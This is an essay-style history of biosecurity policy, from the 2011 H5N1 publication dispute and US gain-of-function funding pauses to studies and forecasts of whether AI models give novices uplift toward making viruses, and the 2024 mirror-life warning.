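Governments acted on the danger of biological catastrophe long before they acted on AI. The United States stopped paying for some virus research in 2014, nine years before the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. Official interest later faded, even after the COVID-19 pandemic. Since 2023 the two concerns have partly merged, because many people now fear AI could help somebody start an epidemic.

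### The bird flu dispute and the funding pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, each submitted a paper about experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Fouchier told the press that his altered virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, whether to publish the papers.

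In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously against publishing either of two papers on H5N1 bird flu in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives fear of misuse as the main reason. The board had no precedent for holding back the results of publicly funded research at that stage, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Three months later it reversed its position, unanimously on one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other.

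The board had proposed a system for overseeing such research in 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* says the board was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began. Rules then came quickly. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, about forty flu researchers voluntarily paused these experiments in January 2012, and the pause lasted a year. In 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding them. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that nature could produce the same virus. If it couldn't, a laboratory failure would be the only likely source of the disease.

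In 2014 leading government laboratories admitted to several accidents with dangerous samples. None of the accidents involved a modified virus, but they made it harder to trust any laboratory's precautions. That October the White House paused federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, with an exception for urgent work. The pause lasted until December 2017.

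Specialists took both sides. The Cambridge Working Group wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks quantitatively and objectively. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that nobody could accurately weigh the risks and benefits of research with unpredictable results. AI researchers now have much the same argument about whether a percentage chance of extinction means anything, although the virologists were arguing about experiments that had already taken place.

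### Before and after Covid-19

In 2017 researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined a "global catastrophic biological risk" as one that could lead to a sudden disaster too large for governments and the private sector to control, even together (quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*). Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that biological weapons would probably not cause human extinction, but that preventing it was still good value because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Matthews had heard a more extreme version of this argument applied to AI two years earlier.

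The Johns Hopkins center also ran exercises in which former officials and executives had to manage an imaginary pandemic. In Clade X, in May 2018, the disease was an engineered virus. In Event 201, in October 2019, it was a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people. Covid-19 appeared within three months. The organisers had chosen the right kind of virus, but they had given no date or probability, so this was not a successful forecast. The center was less good at judging which countries could cope. Also in October 2019, it and its partners published an index that ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, and more than a million Americans later died of Covid-19.

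The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths worldwide during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 per cent of humanity. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill roughly fifty times as many people. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) therefore called the pandemic a "warning shot" in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*.

Budgets changed less than people worried about biological catastrophe had hoped. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress funded little of it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff in 2025. It also reports that Biden had required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, which scientists can order by post, only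 from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. Trump revoked this requirement before it took effect and promised a broader one, but his administration missed its own deadline. In February 2026 nobody in the United States had to use a company that made these checks.

Rules on virus research did become stricter, largely because of the unresolved dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. A policy released in July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful. The policy could apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

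Even people who had asked for tighter rules disliked the wording. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thought it could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects that the government halted in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

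### How AI joined the two fields

Bostrom and the Cambridge centre had treated AI and engineered disease as separate dangers, but chatbots raised the possibility that AI could help people engineer disease. According to *my best 11,600-word guess*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes into the White House in the spring of 2023 to show officials how AI might help someone cause a pandemic. Later in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies that called for stricter safeguards on models that could help with biological weapons.

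Early experiments measured "uplift", meaning how much AI help raises a person's success at a harmful or difficult task, and the results were reassuring. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation compared attack plans that teams had written with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 gave more accurate answers than those with only the internet, but the difference was less than one point on a ten-point scale and not statistically significant. In December 2024 a review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk.

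The companies' judgement changed within months. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the level it classes as high risk. In May Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 had scored 2.53 times as high in a planning exercise as people who did not, and it turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. The December review covered older models, so this does not show that it was wrong. Neither company had shown that a beginner could do the laboratory work with its model. In February 2026 Anthropic was still "not sure" how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

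### A threshold that came years early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, while official opinion was changing, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If these annual rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one.

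The test is to work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. Its designers wanted to measure practical know-how. Sceptics had long considered the lack of it the main obstacle for an amateur with a textbook. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that virologists scored only 22 per cent, even on questions in their own specialities. Teams scored about 40 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 about 45.

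Most of the panel had expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. The institute and the test's makers found that o3 had matched it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. As in the 2022 tournament, the experts had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a test.

The annual risk isn't necessarily 1.5 per cent now. After o3 had passed the threshold, the institute asked a different group of 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3 per cent, even though they were also asked to count outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The second group may simply have been less worried, or people may overreact to an imagined breakthrough and find the real one less impressive. Better safeguards may also explain the result. The first panel thought AI that enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus would raise the yearly risk to 1.25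 per cent, but that better protection of the models and compulsory checks on DNA orders would bring it down to 0.4. By the time of the second survey, the companies had strengthened their models' protection, but the checks on orders were still voluntary.

### The trial of 153 novices

The best evidence against the more alarming estimates is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that represent parts of making a virus. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The graders did not know who had used AI.

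The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out either that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or that it more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

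The width of that interval affects what can be concluded about danger from the trial. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a mechanistic model of attacks by one person. In it, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI helps with planning and also enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). GovAI's summary page gives a smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a sign of how uncertain the inputs are.

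At the top of the trial's interval, the success rate with AI would be about 17 per cent (2.62 × 6.6), nearly 11 points higher than without it. The trial therefore makes an effect as large as the model's look unlikely, but does not quite rule it out. The comparison is rough because the trial's tasks were easier than the whole job. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not have to combine the steps.

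Other results from the trial were slightly more favourable to AI. People who had it got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

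Most participants' work relied on models that are now old, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR suggests running one every six months, since the results will otherwise always describe models that people have stopped using. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which would presumably welcome a reassuring answer. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, and say the funders had no control over the design.

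### Two opposite mistakes

The institute asked its 77 respondents to predict the results before they came out. The figures come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
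| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though only 17 of them took part. Forecasters had overestimated how long AI would take to pass a written test, and then how much it would help amateurs. The experts' figure of 1.5 per cent depended on a link between passing the test and helping amateurs, which turned out to be weaker than they had supposed.

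Learning the result changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without.

A study from the same month as the trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Both results could hold if AI is good at answering questions but much worse at teaching hands-on work. The greatest danger would then come from people who already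 have the training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about a disgruntled virologist than about a novice.

### Opinion in late 2026

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small study of whether the company's new model helped novices more than an existing one. Participants only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says laboratory trials are under way.

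Specialists remain divided. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. That could change as developers improve models designed for biological research, according to the same article. In August 2026, scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses not found in nature. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for several layers of defence before the technology goes further. Yet quite a few scientists think the present safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

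Anthropic said in September that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. This suggests that some people with bad intentions do seek help from AI, but not that they would have succeeded. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence, as of October, that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself.

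### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, the same month as the reassuring review about AI, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror organisms, which did not exist. Many of the molecules in living things have two possible mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but occur in only one. A mirror organism would be a microbe built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists thought making one would take at least a decade, but that if it escaped, it could in the worst case threaten much of life on Earth. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the work.

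The argument had the weaknesses that critics found in Bostrom's. There was no example to test, and a long chain of steps led from the laboratory to the disaster. But some of the people who gave the warning had hoped to build mirror cells, so they were giving up work they cared about. The US policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson found the ban in a footnote and called it excellent. Good warned about ultraintelligent machines 58 years before governments first met to discuss the subject, whereas the warning about mirror life led to a funding ban in 19 months.

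The warning was also much easier to accept because no company sold mirror organisms and few scientists depended on them for a living. Epstein's 2013 condition, that nature could produce the same thing, would have excluded mirror organisms anyway, though he notes that the 2024 policy had dropped it. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban is justified, and universal compliance would leave it unknown whether the danger was real.

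### Evidence, messengers and money

The evidence for biological danger was much better from the start than the evidence for danger from AI. Many natural epidemics have killed millions of people, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists about four decades of laboratory accidents and weapons incidents. Forecasters therefore disagree less about biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a natural epidemic on a catastrophic scale a 1 per cent chance and biological specialists gave it 0.85 per cent.

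The evidence is much weaker for deliberate attacks, which AI might help people carry out. One researcher told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Lack of skill can't be all that has prevented attacks, so giving more people the skill might matter less than it seems. Moulange replies that a few people do intend such attacks, and that the Soviet Union built a very large biological weapons programme.

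The two concerns also had different advocates. Virologists and government advisers led the argument about biological risk from the beginning, while the philosophers and forum writers who worried about AI had to persuade AI researchers that the risk was worth discussing at all. AI executives have since become some of the most vocal people on biological risk. In June 2026 scientists and company staff signed an open letter asking for stricter checks on synthetic DNA, and the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria names Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the company heads who signed a letter about AI and biological weapons. David Manheim, a specialist in catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most measures that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI.

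Some of the same philanthropists pay for work on both dangers, but governments have always been the main funders of virus research. In 2014 and 2026, officials could therefore stop experiments by refusing to fund them, without a new law. Private companies pay to train the largest AI models, so withholding grants would not stop that training. Epstein points out that even in biology, controlling privately funded research would take new regulations or an act of Congress.
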